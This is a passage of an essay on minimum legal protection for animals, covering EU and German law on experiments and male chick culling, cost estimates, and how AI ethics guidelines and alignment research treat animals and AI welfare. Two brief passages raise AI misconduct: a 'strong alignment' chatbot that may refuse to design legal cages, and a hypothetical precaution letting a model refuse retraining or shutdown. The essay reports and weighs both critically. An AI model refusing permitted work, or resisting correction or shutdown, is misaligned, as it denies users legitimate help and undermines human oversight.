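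Prosecutors also need evidence and money. The Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, published a report for the Act's twentieth anniversary describing a "gulf" between the protection animals have in law and what happens to them, according to Vet Times' *'Put animals back into welfare law', new report warns Defra* (2026). The foundation thinks the existing duties are powerful and that the government should use them, so the refusal to set a minimum enforcement budget matters more.

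### Weighing harm in animal experiments

EU Directive 2010/63 contains the most explicit duty to weigh animals' interests. Researchers need a public authority's permission for any project on live vertebrates or cephalopods. Before granting it, the authority must judge whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' pain, suffering and distress. The directive also requires researchers to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and reduce their suffering. If EU law recognises a method that gives the required result without live animals, researchers must use it, however much they expect to gain from the experiment.

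Regulators can refuse experiments on these grounds, though the best-known cases arose under national laws with a similar test. In 2009 Switzerland's highest court upheld the refusal of two experiments on macaques in Zurich because the burden on the monkeys outweighed the uncertain benefits. In 2008 the German city-state of Bremen had refused to renew a neuroscientist's permission to experiment on macaques, but he appealed and a Bremen court ruled for him in 2012. It is not surprising that similar tests produced opposite results, since the laws don't specify how much weight to give the harms and benefits.

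It is hard to tell how often the directive changes an experiment. The annual statistics it requires cover how many animals researchers used and how badly the animals suffered, but not how many projects authorities turned down. Even with a full count of refusals, a low rate could mean either that authorities approve almost anything or that researchers redesign projects they expect authorities to refuse. Telling these apart would require comparing first drafts with approved versions to see how much the number of animals or the amount of pain fell.

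The duty to use an alternative is easier to enforce than the duty to weigh animals' interests, but someone still has to check that it is followed. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Its Animal Sentience Committee asked ministers how they would stop officials from licensing procedures when alternatives exist, according to a summary from Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that tracks Parliament.

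### The German ruling on male chicks

Farmers breed one kind of chicken for eggs and another for meat. Males of the egg-laying kind gain weight too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so German hatcheries used to kill about 45 million of them a year shortly after they hatched, mostly with carbon dioxide.

Germany's Animal Welfare Act forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm "without reasonable cause". Unlike most such laws in Europe, it protects an animal's life as well as its welfare. In 2013 a local authority ordered a hatchery to stop killing male chicks from the start of 2015. The hatchery, which killed about 200,000 of them a year, sued and won in two lower courts. One court reasoned that rearing the males made no economic sense and that no alternative was available.

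The Federal Administrative Court took a different view of saving money. According to its *Press release no. 47/2019 of 13 June 2019*, a cause is reasonable only if it serves a legitimate human interest that outweighs the animal's interest in the circumstances. Saving money is a legitimate interest, but an economically sensible practice can still fail the test. Germany made animal welfare a constitutional goal of the state in 2002, and the court thought this had increased the weight judges should give it.

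The court had to explain why killing a chick was worse than slaughtering a pig, which remains legal. It admitted that slaughter doesn't involve a real balance between the animal's interest in living and the owner's interest in using it. But it said that people use the pig, while the hatchery produces the male chick knowing that it will throw the chick away, so the chick's life is "denied any value in its own right".

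This is very close to the distinction between giving animals no moral consideration and giving them some. The industry had treated a chick's life as worth nothing, so the court could rule without saying how much it was worth.

The hatchery still won. Authorities had accepted the killing for decades, and machines that could determine a chick's sex inside the egg were nearly ready. Without a transition, hatcheries would have had to start rearing millions of males, then switch methods soon afterwards. The court accepted the wish to avoid changing twice as a reasonable cause for continuing a little longer, but it did not set a deadline. Although the court had said the chicks deserved better, hatcheries could go on killing them until a ban passed by Parliament took effect on 1 January 2022.

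### What the ban cost

The German Federal Government's *Draft Act amending the Animal Welfare Act* (2021) estimated that sexing chicks in the egg would add 1 to 3 cents to the cost of each egg sold. Using the middle figure of 2 cents, minus 0.77 cents in savings, it estimated a total of about €147.5 million a year for 12 billion eggs. That is roughly 15 cents per dozen eggs, or €3.28 for each of the 45 million chicks.

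The draft may greatly overestimate the savings. It describes the 0.77 cents as a saving per *hatching* egg, the kind that produces a chick, but applies it to every egg people eat. Each hen hatches from one egg and lays hundreds. If the draft's description is right, the savings nearly vanish, and the cost rises to about €240 million, or over €5 per chick.

Costs have probably fallen since. A German market analyst quoted in WATTAgNet's *German male chick culling could create market disadvantage* expected sexing to cost less than one cent per egg in the medium term. In 2026, according to FarmingUK, leaked European Commission documents put the cost of ending chick killing across the EU at around 0.1 cents per egg. That is roughly 30 cents per chick, though the estimate is provisional.

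The cost matters because the ban prevents much less suffering per animal than a ban on cages does. If a human year is valued at $250,000, as it was for cages, a minute of healthy life is worth about 48 cents. Suppose that gassing takes a minute, that this minute is ten times as bad for a chick as a healthy minute is good, and that the chick has a weight of 0.24. Sparing the chick that minute is then worth a little over a dollar, or about €1, which is less than Germany's estimated cost but more than the EU's. These figures are invented apart from the costs, but anyone who thinks only suffering matters should probably have wanted Germany to ban cages first.

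Besides suffering, the court objected to creating a life in order to discard it. Sexing the egg only partly answers that objection, because the hatchery still discards the embryo. But unlike a chick, a young enough embryo almost certainly feels nothing.

Deciding when embryos become too old to kill has proved difficult. The draft assumed that embryos might begin to feel pain after the sixth day of incubation and proposed to ban killing them from the seventh day, starting in 2024. Parliament later moved the limit to the thirteenth day. *Ban of day-old chick culling* (2026) warns that neither the presence of pain pathways nor electrical recordings of the brain can prove that an embryo perceives pain, and calls for more research to guide policy.

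### What happened to the chicks and the hatcheries

Hatcheries' two main options after the ban were to sex the eggs or raise the males. Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing is Now the Main Method of Avoiding Chick Culling* reports that sexing had grown from 30 percent of cases in 2022 to 70 percent. The figure comes from KAT, which certifies about 90 percent of the eggs in German shops.

The other males are raised for meat. aviNews, a poultry trade publication, describes farms in Germany and Poland that slaughter them at 14 weeks, when they weigh about 1.45 kilograms, and sell the meat as canned chicken, goulash and stew. Each egg carries a surcharge of 2.5 cents, which goes mainly to compensate the farmers who raise the males. If those 14 weeks contain more misery than pleasure, the ban has left the males worse off than a quick death on their first day would have.

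Some of the killing probably moved abroad, because Germany's ban on chick culling applies to hatcheries in Germany but not to imported eggs. Germany's agriculture ministry (BMEL) had warned in *Phasing-out of chick culling* that a ban made sense only if businesses didn't leave, and it had spent several million euros on alternatives since 2008. Even so, Fleischbranche's *"Export hit" killing chicks* (2022) reported that almost 40 percent of German hatcheries had closed since 2021 and that imports of chicks were rising. The article relays complaints from an egg producers' association, which had a motive to stress the damage because it wanted compensation and an EU-wide ban. But a shift abroad is easy to believe, since analysts had predicted one to the Netherlands, where the killing is still legal.

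Other countries have followed unevenly. Our World in Data's *Banning of chick culling* (2026) lists a full ban in Luxembourg and an Italian ban that takes effect at the end of 2026. Switzerland forbids shredding live chicks but lets hatcheries gas them. France has a ban, but according to aviNews, its egg industry ended the agreement that paid for sexing nearly a year before it was due to expire, after supermarkets in a price war refused to keep contributing.

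In-ovo sexing has spread even where the law doesn't require it. AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU* reports that it covers 52 percent of the laying flock in Norway, which has no ban, and over 85 percent in Switzerland. It is therefore harder to tell how much of the change the German law caused. The law may have helped indirectly by giving the machines' makers a large, certain market. Human Progress reposts an estimate from Innovate Animal Ag that hatcheries worldwide have removed more than 281 million male embryos before hatching since 2021.

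### Animals that the law leaves out

A legislature can weaken a duty without changing its wording by excluding the animals that would make it expensive to meet. In the United States, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires slaughterhouses to make livestock insensible to pain before killing them. The Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, so the law covers fewer than one in fifty of the land animals that Americans slaughter. The table gives approximate figures for this and other gaps in coverage.

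| Law | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| US slaughter law | About 160 million cattle, pigs and sheep a year | More than 9 billion chickens and other birds a year |
| US law on laboratory animals | About 800,000 animals a year | Rats and mice bred for research, with estimates from about 10 million to over 100 million a year |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 (England and Wales) | Vertebrates that people keep or control | Most wild animals, and octopuses, crabs and lobsters |
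| German chick ban | About 45 million male chicks a year, before the ban | Chicks killed abroad to supply Germany with hens and eggs |

The range for rats and mice is so wide partly because laboratories don't have to report animals that the law doesn't cover. Excluding animals from the law can therefore hide how many are used, as well as leave them unprotected.

Exclusions can also apply to practices. Most American states ban cruelty to animals but exempt common or customary farming methods. A farmer who castrates piglets without a painkiller that costs a few cents is usually safe from prosecution if other farmers do the same, so a painful practice gains legal protection as it spreads. New Jersey's supreme court recognized this problem in 2008, when it struck down regulations that treated any "routine husbandry practice" as humane. But it left in place rules that allowed narrow crates for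 pigs and calves.

In 2022 the British Parliament recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient but left them out of some of the main laws that protect animals. A cook can therefore boil a lobster alive, even though ministers are supposed to consider its welfare when they make policy. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, describes an open letter in which he and 125 other academics and professionals asked ministers to extend the laws to these animals. They also want regular reviews of new evidence, because nothing currently obliges the government to look again when scientists learn more about insects.

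### Do welfare laws protect only efficient use?

Gary Francione, who wants to abolish the use of animals, thinks these gaps exist because the law treats animals as property. He argues that weighing an owner's interests against an animal's therefore means weighing a person against a thing that the person owns, and the owner nearly always wins. In practice, he says, "unnecessary" suffering means suffering that doesn't help anyone to use the animal, so welfare laws forbid little besides waste. For example, a farmer can't legally starve his cows for no reason but can cage hens to produce cheap eggs.

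American slaughter law fits his theory well. Congress justified it partly by saying that humane slaughter would make the work safer, improve the meat and save money. An unconscious animal doesn't kick workers or bruise itself. Customary farming exemptions fit even better, since they let an industry decide which suffering is necessary. Nina Lanzer similarly argues, in an article on the chick rulings, that lawyers in Germany usually accept commercial interests as a reasonable cause for killing and ignore the moral standing that the Act gives animals.

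But the chick ban is difficult to explain this way. Gassing male chicks was the efficient method, and the court said that efficiency was not enough to justify it. The industry then had to spend more to produce the same eggs. The EU also banned barren battery cages in 2012, although they were cheaper to run, and California voters raised farmers' costs by banning the sale of eggs from caged hens. England and Wales went further in 2000 with a ban on fur farming that closed every mink farm, which a law protecting only the efficient use of mink would not have done.

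Francione could reply that these victories are small. British fur farming was a tiny industry, and people in Britain can still buy imported fur. The EU replaced battery cages with "enriched" ones that give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, a little more than a sheet of A4 paper. The German court waited for a technology that would let the industry continue as before. These cases suggest that the law sometimes makes owners give up money for an animal's sake, which Francione denies, but that the amount is usually small.

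His theory also explains general duties better than specific ones. A court can easily read a ban on "unnecessary" suffering as allowing whatever the industry normally does, but it has much less room to interpret a ban on a named practice, such as killing chicks or keeping mink. The German case required both kinds of law. The general duty had been in force since 1972 and did nothing for male chicks for over forty years, but without it the court would have had no reason to rule as it did, and Parliament might not have acted.

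### Counting animals in cost-benefit analysis

Governments often estimate the costs and benefits of a rule before adopting it, but these estimates seldom include effects on animals. The German draft law on chicks has entries for the budget, the public, businesses, the authorities and the price of eggs, but it puts no value on what happens to the chicks. Its figures therefore show a cost of €147.5 million and no benefit.

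One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for a reform. Germany has roughly 41 million households, so if each would pay €3.60 a year to end chick killing, the benefit would match the estimated cost. Economists already value clean rivers and quiet neighbourhoods this way. But the method counts the chick only as a source of human satisfaction. Sparing a rat from a glue trap would count for very little if few people felt sorry for rats. The answers also depend on what people know about hatcheries.

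A government could instead value the effect on the animals directly by applying a moral weight, as in the threshold calculation for hens. This considers animals for their own sake, but it requires an official weight that many people would dispute. It could also produce very large totals for insects unless the government limited how small benefits add up. Officials shouldn't simply add the result to what people say they would pay, because much of that amount reflects concern for the same suffering, which would be counted twice.

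Under the least controversial method, officials would calculate what a rule costs for each animal it helps and publish the figure, such as €3.28 per chick, without assigning a weight to the animals' interests. Legislators who voted against the rule would have to accept that sparing a chick wasn't worth that much to them. Regulators already use similar break-even calculations for benefits they can't price. The figure should account for chicks that are killed in another country instead, because a ban that moves half the killing abroad protects fewer animals than it appears to.

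In Britain, the Treasury's Green Book already tells departments how to appraise their policies, and the Animal Sentience Committee tells officials where to ask for guidance on it. If the Green Book required a cost per animal for every policy with a large effect on animals, the committee could judge ministers' regard for animal welfare by a more definite standard than whether they had thought about it.

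### Reform in the EU and the UK in 2026

The European Commission plans to present its long-delayed proposal on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK describes a leaked draft that would give farmers with existing cages 12 years to replace them, so the last cages might not disappear until 2040. New or refurbished farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Hatcheries, which now kill around 330 million male chicks a year across the EU, would have five years to stop, or ten if they export chicks outside the bloc. The Commission expects the package to raise egg prices by about half a percent, a tenth of the premium that a majority of Europeans say they would pay for better welfare.

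The draft would impose comparable standards on imported poultry products to avoid Germany's problem. But Infobae's *Adiós a las gallinas enjauladas* (2026) reports that the Commission is considering an exemption that would let hatcheries kill chicks painlessly if the bodies are fed to pets, zoo animals or wildlife. Spanish producers welcome the idea because most of their male chicks are already used this way. If the exemption survives, Spanish hatcheries could carry on much as they do now.

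The text could still change before December. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on it, which Spain's egg industry expects to take a year to 18 months. Producers want more than 12 years and extra public money, while campaigners call 12 years far too long.

Britain may move faster on cages. The government has proposed banning new cages from January 2027 and phasing out the rest by January 2032. It received about 39,000 responses to its consultation and promised a decision by the end of 2026. A separate consultation on stunning pigs with carbon dioxide closes on 21 December.

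## What would a minimum mean for AI systems?

A farmer who has to replace her hens' cages can now ask a chatbot what to build. Whether the answer takes the hens into account depends on how the developer trained the model. Until recently, most people who wrote about AI ethics did not consider animals.

### Owe and Baum's survey

In 2021 Owe and Baum found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, or in 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. They also found none in 38 of 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and 13 of 17 chapters of another academic anthology. The only nonhumans that got dedicated attention in either book were AI systems themselves.

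In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) looked for discussion of animals in 72 statements of AI ethics principles and more than 200 papers and books. They found it in one statement, from the Serbian government, and in 7 of the papers and books. The welfare of conscious machines, which they called "so far merely hypothetical", came up far more often than animal welfare.

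Owe and Baum made five suggestions:

1. Researchers should study how to balance humans against nonhumans, and look for bias against nonhumans in the language that AI systems learn from.
2. Statements of principles should explicitly recognise the intrinsic value of nonhumans.
3. Organisations choosing which AI projects to pursue should consider ones that help nonhumans, such as the wildlife projects that Microsoft supported through its AI for Earth program.
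4. Decisions about developing or using a system should count the harm it does to nonhumans by accident, for example through its energy use.
5. Designers should work out how to build nonhuman interests into AI systems, since some methods for teaching a system human values don't apply to nonhumans. A hen can't rate a chatbot's answers, for instance.

Research has advanced the most since then, while statements of principles have changed much less. Several teams have tested how language models (the systems behind chatbots) treat animals, and some have tried to train models to treat animals better.

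### What guidelines and company rules say now

Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) report in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that most guidelines, including those of the G20, Microsoft and Google, still leave animals out. Australia's principles refer to "human, societal and environmental wellbeing", and those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to "people and planet". Such phrases could cover animals but don't have to. For example, a company can look after the environment by cutting its data centres' water use without considering animals.

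Other documents mention animals but require little. UNESCO's recommendation on AI refers to animal welfare in its preamble. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, mentions animals in the introduction to its roughly 250-page guidelines, but not in the principles. The exception is the Montréal Declaration, whose first principle is that AI must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. But citizens' panels in Montréal began work on it in 2017, so it doesn't show that attitudes have changed since the survey.

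The European Union's texts on AI show how easily animals can be left out. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, an important precursor to the AI Act, asked developers to consider risks to animals. The Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't mention animals. Animals were included again in 2025, after some people pressed for it, in a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act. According to Coghlan and colleagues, the code gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of the systemic risks that developers of general-purpose models should look for.

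The code also lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but harm to animals isn't one of them. A developer can therefore consider the risk to hens, decide that it is not systemic, and change nothing, much as a British minister can pay due regard to animals and still go ahead with a policy unchanged.

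Some critics think voluntary guidelines are worthless, or even make ethical AI less likely. Coghlan and colleagues expect them to have modest benefits, partly because governments sometimes turn guidance into law. The AI Act is a discouraging example, since it includes the environment but leaves out animals.

The rules that a company uses to train its own model have a more direct effect. *Why current language models should align* (2026), by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, cites Anthropic's written "constitution" for its Claude models, which refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". The group calls this a limited step but takes it as proof that a developer can include animals in its rules. The phrase clearly means that animals matter for their own sake, but it doesn't specify how much a hen should count against a farmer's profits. The only way to find out how much weight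 Claude gives the hen is to test it.

### The case for basic alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on chosen intentions, preferences or values, which are usually human ones. In *AI Alignment*, Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer (2025) argue that developers should add a basic level of concern for animal welfare. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs.
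2. AI systems whose training largely disregards animals are likely to harm them, both soon and in the long term.
3. Giving these systems a basic concern for animals would significantly reduce the harm, and developers could do it cheaply.
4. So developers have strong moral reasons to do it.

Singer thinks equal interests count equally, but this argument depends only on the low-cost rule. Kagan and Regan can both accept the first premise, though Regan would go much further. The premise also fits polls in which most Europeans say they would pay a little more for better farms. Carruthers would reject it, and a Kantian might accept it only for the sake of human character.

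The second and third premises are factual and harder to establish. A chatbot that recommends a cage harms no animal directly, but it can influence the person who builds one. *AI for One Welfare*, by animal welfare scientists, cites evidence that ChatGPT can sway users' moral judgements even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, and warns that this could bias decisions about livestock. But a farmer with a loan to repay may care much more about the price of the cage than about how the chatbot describes it. The premises are easier to establish for systems that act without human approval, such as a self-driving car choosing its route or software that buys eggs for a canteen.

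Developers could train a model this way using any of three existing methods that Animal Ethics describes. They can write down principles and have the model revise its own answers to fit them. They can have people compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Or they can teach the model a set of rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. With each method, developers could add a rule against causing serious suffering that could easily be avoided. The people comparing answers would then need instructions to mark down any answer that broke the rule, since they might not notice it on their own.

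Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to companies and governments, and Moret describes the policies as low-cost. Animal Ethics recommends, among other measures, tests for bias against animals, independent audits, publication of the values behind a model's training, and explicit provisions on animals in AI regulation. Publication seems especially useful because customers can't object to a rule that nobody outside the company has seen.

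### One request at four levels of concern

Suppose the farmer keeps 50,000 hens where cages are still legal. She asks a chatbot to design new housing that produces eggs as cheaply as possible, and doesn't ask about welfare. *Assert, don't describe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that users rarely ask a model for its view of animal welfare, and that the model's stance shows in how it frames practical advice.

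Animal Ethics distinguishes strong, basic and minimal alignment. The table shows how a model at each of these levels, and a model with no concern for animals, would respond to the farmer's request.

| Level of concern | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Designs the cheapest legal cages, and discusses the hens' health only where it affects the number of eggs |
| Minimal | Designs the same cages, but says plainly that hens suffer in them |
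| Basic | Designs the cages, compares them with an aviary on cost and on pain, and recommends the aviary if a buyer would cover most of the difference |
| Strong | Recommends against cages even if the farmer would lose a lot of money, and may refuse to design them |

Minimal alignment, as Animal Ethics uses the term, is mostly about language. A model should not trivialise suffering or treat hens as objects. This might not amount to minimum consideration, because the model could describe the hens' misery accurately and still give the same advice whatever the price. The description would count as minimum consideration if it led the model or the farmer to choose differently.

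Under basic alignment, the answer depends on who pays. New equipment for 50,000 hens could cost over $2 million, and an extra 19 cents a dozen comes to almost $240,000 a year. If a supermarket will pay 19 cents more a dozen for cage-free eggs, the farmer gives up very little and the chatbot should recommend the aviary. Without such a buyer, the cost to her is significant by any ordinary standard, and basic alignment lets her build the cages. A legislator who asked the same chatbot whether to ban cages could get a different answer, because each household would pay only about $10 more a year. Anyone writing a low-cost rule for a chatbot therefore has to decide whether to count the cost to the user, the developer or everyone affected.

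Even when the reasons for using cages outweigh the reasons against, a chatbot can help animals with little effort and without stopping the farmer from doing what she wants. It needs only a few seconds to mention that an aviary would spare each hen 275 hours of disabling pain. If she chooses an aviary, it can suggest ramps between the levels, which reduce falls and broken bones.

Strong alignment would move the decision much further from what the farmer wants. If a hen has a weight of 0.24, with no further discount, keeping 50,000 hens out of cages for a year is worth $300 million, over a thousand times the added cost of production. A model that accepted this valuation would have to treat the farmer's losses as trivial. If it refused to help, the farmer could ask another chatbot, and the hens would gain nothing. She might have listened to a model that answered her question and added a comparison.

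Some users will still resent welfare advice they didn't ask for. Animal Ethics replies that no alignment is neutral, because deciding which harms a model should avoid already involves a moral judgement. Giving animals no weight is indeed such a judgement, but some alternatives are easier to justify to a user than others. A model that tells the farmer a fact about pain imposes less on them than one that refuses to design a legal building.

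### When basic concern is too little

In a 2026 commentary on Tse and colleagues' paper, Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker argued that basic concern is sometimes not enough and that developers could feasibly do more.

Their point is strongest for AI systems with a lot of control over animals. Farms already use AI to monitor and manage conditions inside sheds. If such a system sets the temperature, air and light for 50,000 chickens, almost everything that happens to them depends on it, so it seems too lenient to let it ignore their suffering whenever relief would noticeably cut profits. People usually expect more of someone who looks after an animal than of a passer-by. A chatbot that summarises emails has much less responsibility for animals and fewer chances to help them.

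Tse and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. In their reply, *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026), they say they limited themselves to basic alignment for practical reasons, not on principle, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. They agree that different uses of AI may call for different degrees of concern. Moret adds on his website that giving animals' interests adequate consideration requires moving beyond the basic level as this becomes "both feasible and desirable".

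The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what developers can do now. The exchange also shows that people can agree on basic alignment but disagree considerably about what should follow it. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to* arranges possible aims on a spectrum from broad values, such as not being speciesist, to specific goals, such as ending factory farming. Specific goals are easier to test for, but far fewer people share them.

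In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Moret had earlier made a much stronger proposal for a superintelligent AI, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested giving such a system the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had much longer to reflect. Moret proposed that the system directly consider the interests of every sentient being, including animals and any sentient machines.

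Moret reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has offered two reasons to rely on human preferences instead. First, people already care about animals, so a system that served human preferences would protect animals to that extent. Second, it's hard to justify asking people to build a machine that gives more weight to animals than they themselves do.

Moret replies by imagining a superintelligence that served only the reflective wishes of the chief executive whose company built it. The executive might turn out to care about everyone else, but nobody else should have to rely on that. Animals would be in a worse position than those people if the system served only humans, because people generally care less about other species than about each other. Humanity's record on factory farming gives little reason to trust that reflection would change this. Moret admits that other considerations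 might outweigh his reasons, and that it is unclear which proposal would be best to attempt in practice.

His comparison is a good reply to the hope that human preferences will be enough. Russell's other point is a more serious problem for strong alignment, because a developer who imposed equal consideration would overrule most of the system's users. It is a much weaker objection to basic alignment, which asks for about as much concern as most people already claim to have.

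### How language models treat animals

*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of two chatbots, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1. The test scored their answers on truthfulness and on how much consideration they gave to animals' interests. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, and larger tests soon followed.

AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, tests whether language models' answers are likely to increase or decrease harm to animals. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, it has 4,350 questions. Of these, 1,850 came from animal-related communities on Reddit, and the other 2,500 combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates. The templates include questions about what an animal is "good for" and how much to pay to prevent harm, as well as dilemmas. Three leading language models judged the answers,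 and the results differed significantly between the models tested, kinds of animal and types of question.

Models can mark thousands of answers, but they may have the bias that the test is meant to detect. A model that judges cages acceptable, for example, could give a good score to an answer that recommends one. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* asked models whether each of about a thousand statements was speciesist and whether it was morally acceptable. The models were good at recognising speciesist statements but often judged them acceptable.

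When the researchers asked models to write freely, they often defended or normalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Likely causes include human writing that treats factory farming as normal and training that rewards answers people like, though the researchers couldn't confirm either. Like many participants in Caviola's studies, the models gave farmed animals less protection than pets.

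The models' choices about whom to save were less like people's. They chose to save one human over several animals even more often than people did. But when the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal had greater capacities, they tended to favour it. Most human participants in *Humans First* preferred the human in both situations. The models may be ranking beings by intelligence instead of species, which would disadvantage hens and people like Fred.

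These tests used models that developers have since replaced, so the results may not describe current ones. They also can't show whether a model meets the minimum, since a model can mention suffering without changing its advice. A more direct test would ask for the highest extra cost at which the model still recommends cage-free eggs. By the earlier figures, a limit of 19 cents a dozen corresponds to weighting a hen at about one five-thousandth of a human, and a limit of a dollar corresponds to about one thousandth. Testers would have to hide the question inside ordinary business requests, because a model's budget recommendations might not match its answers about ethics.

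### Training models to care more

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces a shorter test called ANIMA, with 26 questions covering 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. The researchers also tried to change how models reason by teaching them, during midtraining, to associate being a helpful, harmless and honest AI with compassion for animals. Midtraining comes after a model has learned from a huge amount of general text and before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant. The researchers chose animals partly because developers pay little attention to them in training, which makes the effects of new material easier to see.

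A forum post about this method, *How midtraining can help robustly align LLMs to animals*, describes training models on artificial documents. The training had a larger effect when the documents presented compassion as something well-trained AI systems naturally develop than when they discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. The models also became more compassionate towards humans, and tests of their abilities and safety showed no significant decline.

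If this holds up, it supports the claim that basic alignment requires little sacrifice, because a model could show concern for animals without disadvantaging people or losing abilities. But the evidence comes from people who want the method to work. Developers also train their models extensively after this stage, which could weaken the effect. And writing more compassionately about hens doesn't show that a model would recommend spending more on their barn.

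### Low-cost precautions for AI systems themselves

AI systems may also be among the nonhumans that deserve consideration. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon have interests that matter morally. They rely on the probability argument for considering beings that might matter, and ask AI companies to do three things:

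- **Acknowledge** that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue.
- **Assess** how likely it is that particular systems have welfare, and that particular policies are good or bad for them.
- **Prepare** policies for treating such systems with an appropriate level of concern.

These steps require little of companies, and Long and colleagues chose them so that companies could later make more demanding decisions thoughtfully. They also warn against looking only at chatbots, because people may overlook a system that matters morally if nobody designed it to look or act like a human.

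Like the duty to examine effects on hens, these steps don't guarantee that any decision will change. The argument for starting with them is that nobody knows what would help an AI system. Scientists can measure how long a hen spends in pain and what she gives up to reach a nest, but a language model that says it is distressed may only be repeating what people write when they are distressed. Moret helped develop the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence from many theories of consciousness. Its first results, in 2026, were evidence against 2024 language models being conscious, but the evidence was not decisive.

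Anthropic has acted on the issue as well as acknowledging it. It hired a researcher to work on AI welfare in 2024 and announced a research programme in April 2025. That August it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse, and said it did so mainly as part of its work on AI welfare. In November it promised to keep the weights of each publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Its reasons included safety and users' attachment to older models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

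Claude's ability to end a conversation may meet the standard of minimum consideration, since Anthropic changed its product partly for the model's possible sake. The company gave up very little, because the feature affects hardly any users. It is much less clear that the feature benefits Claude. It can't if Claude feels nothing, and even if Claude does feel something, nobody knows whether ending a conversation brings relief.

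In an August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous, because it could encourage people to believe that chatbots suffer and to campaign for their rights. He wants developers to avoid building systems that seem conscious. The danger is real, since many people already become attached to chatbots. But it is a stronger objection to dramatic announcements than to careful assessment, which could also give people grounds to conclude that a chatbot feels nothing.

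A harder objection is that concern for AI systems could conflict with keeping them under control. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad argue that developers need to avoid both creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, but that measures against the first danger can make the second more likely. In *AI Welfare Risks* (2025), Moret similarly argues that two standard ways of making AI safe, restricting what advanced systems may do and training them with rewards and penalties, could each harm the systems if they have welfare. Developers could avoid the conflict by never building systems that merit consideration, and most Americans in the AIMS survey would support a ban on sentient AI. Bradley and Saad think this option may be unrealistic and may not remain available for long.

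Precautions that place little burden on humans mostly avoid the conflict. An old model kept in storage can't act, and a model that ends an abusive conversation gains no power over anyone. Long and colleagues recommend only steps compatible with safety work, and think some may help it. The conflict becomes serious if a precaution would loosen human control, for instance by letting a model refuse retraining or shutdown. Such a precaution could do humans very great harm, so a rule that requires only precautions with little burden would not include it.

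## Does asking for the minimum help or hinder stronger protection?

A chatbot that mentions aviaries and a law that makes ministers consider crabs both require very little of people. Some campaigners hope that people who agree to a little will later agree to more. Others think small requests protect the use of animals by making people feel better about it.

### Francione's case against welfare reform

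Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily. In *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education* (2012), Gary Francione calls this principle a platitude and treats the agreement on it as part of the problem. He points out that people have accepted it for two hundred years, yet they now use more animals, in worse ways, than ever before.

Francione thinks welfare reforms reassure people about eating animals. Groups that campaign for better treatment also endorse labels for higher-welfare meat and give awards to companies that improve. In his view, shoppers who see such a label conclude that the animals were fine and keep eating them without guilt. He cites news stories about vegetarians who returned to meat once they could buy it from humane farms. In *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), written with the British political theorist Robert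 Garner, he called welfare reforms "probably worse than useless". Salzani (2011) quotes the remark in *Animal Rights*, a review.

Francione favours gradual change and denies that he wants all or nothing. He wants people to become vegan one at a time, until there are enough of them to win bans on using animals. He estimates that if American campaigners had put much of their money into vegan education since the late 1980s, there would be "many hundreds of thousands" more vegans, and the fall in demand would have prevented more suffering than all welfare reforms combined. He bases this estimate on the tens of millions of dollars that groups spent on reform, not on evidence of how many people become vegan for each dollar spent on education.

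### Garner's reply

Garner agrees that people treat animals unjustly, but thinks campaigners also need a theory for a society that won't yet do what justice requires. Philosophers call this non-ideal theory, a term from John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice for Animals* (2013) sets out Garner's ideal, which gives animals a right not to suffer at human hands and allows people to kill them only for very weighty reasons. For now, he thinks campaigners should aim for a rule that forbids making animals suffer for human benefit but permits painless killing. The philosopher Brian Berkey (2014), in a review also titled *A Theory of Justice for Animals*, finds it plausible to tackle suffering first because it is the most urgent injustice.

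Even this interim goal goes far beyond minimum consideration, since it would rule out cages and painful experiments. But Garner also favors smaller reforms aimed at unnecessary suffering, partly because they attract the most support. According to *Animal Protection*, the University of Leicester's account of his influence on policy, he argues that someone who wants to abolish animal use can consistently campaign for such reforms, and he rejects the claim that these reforms reassure the public.

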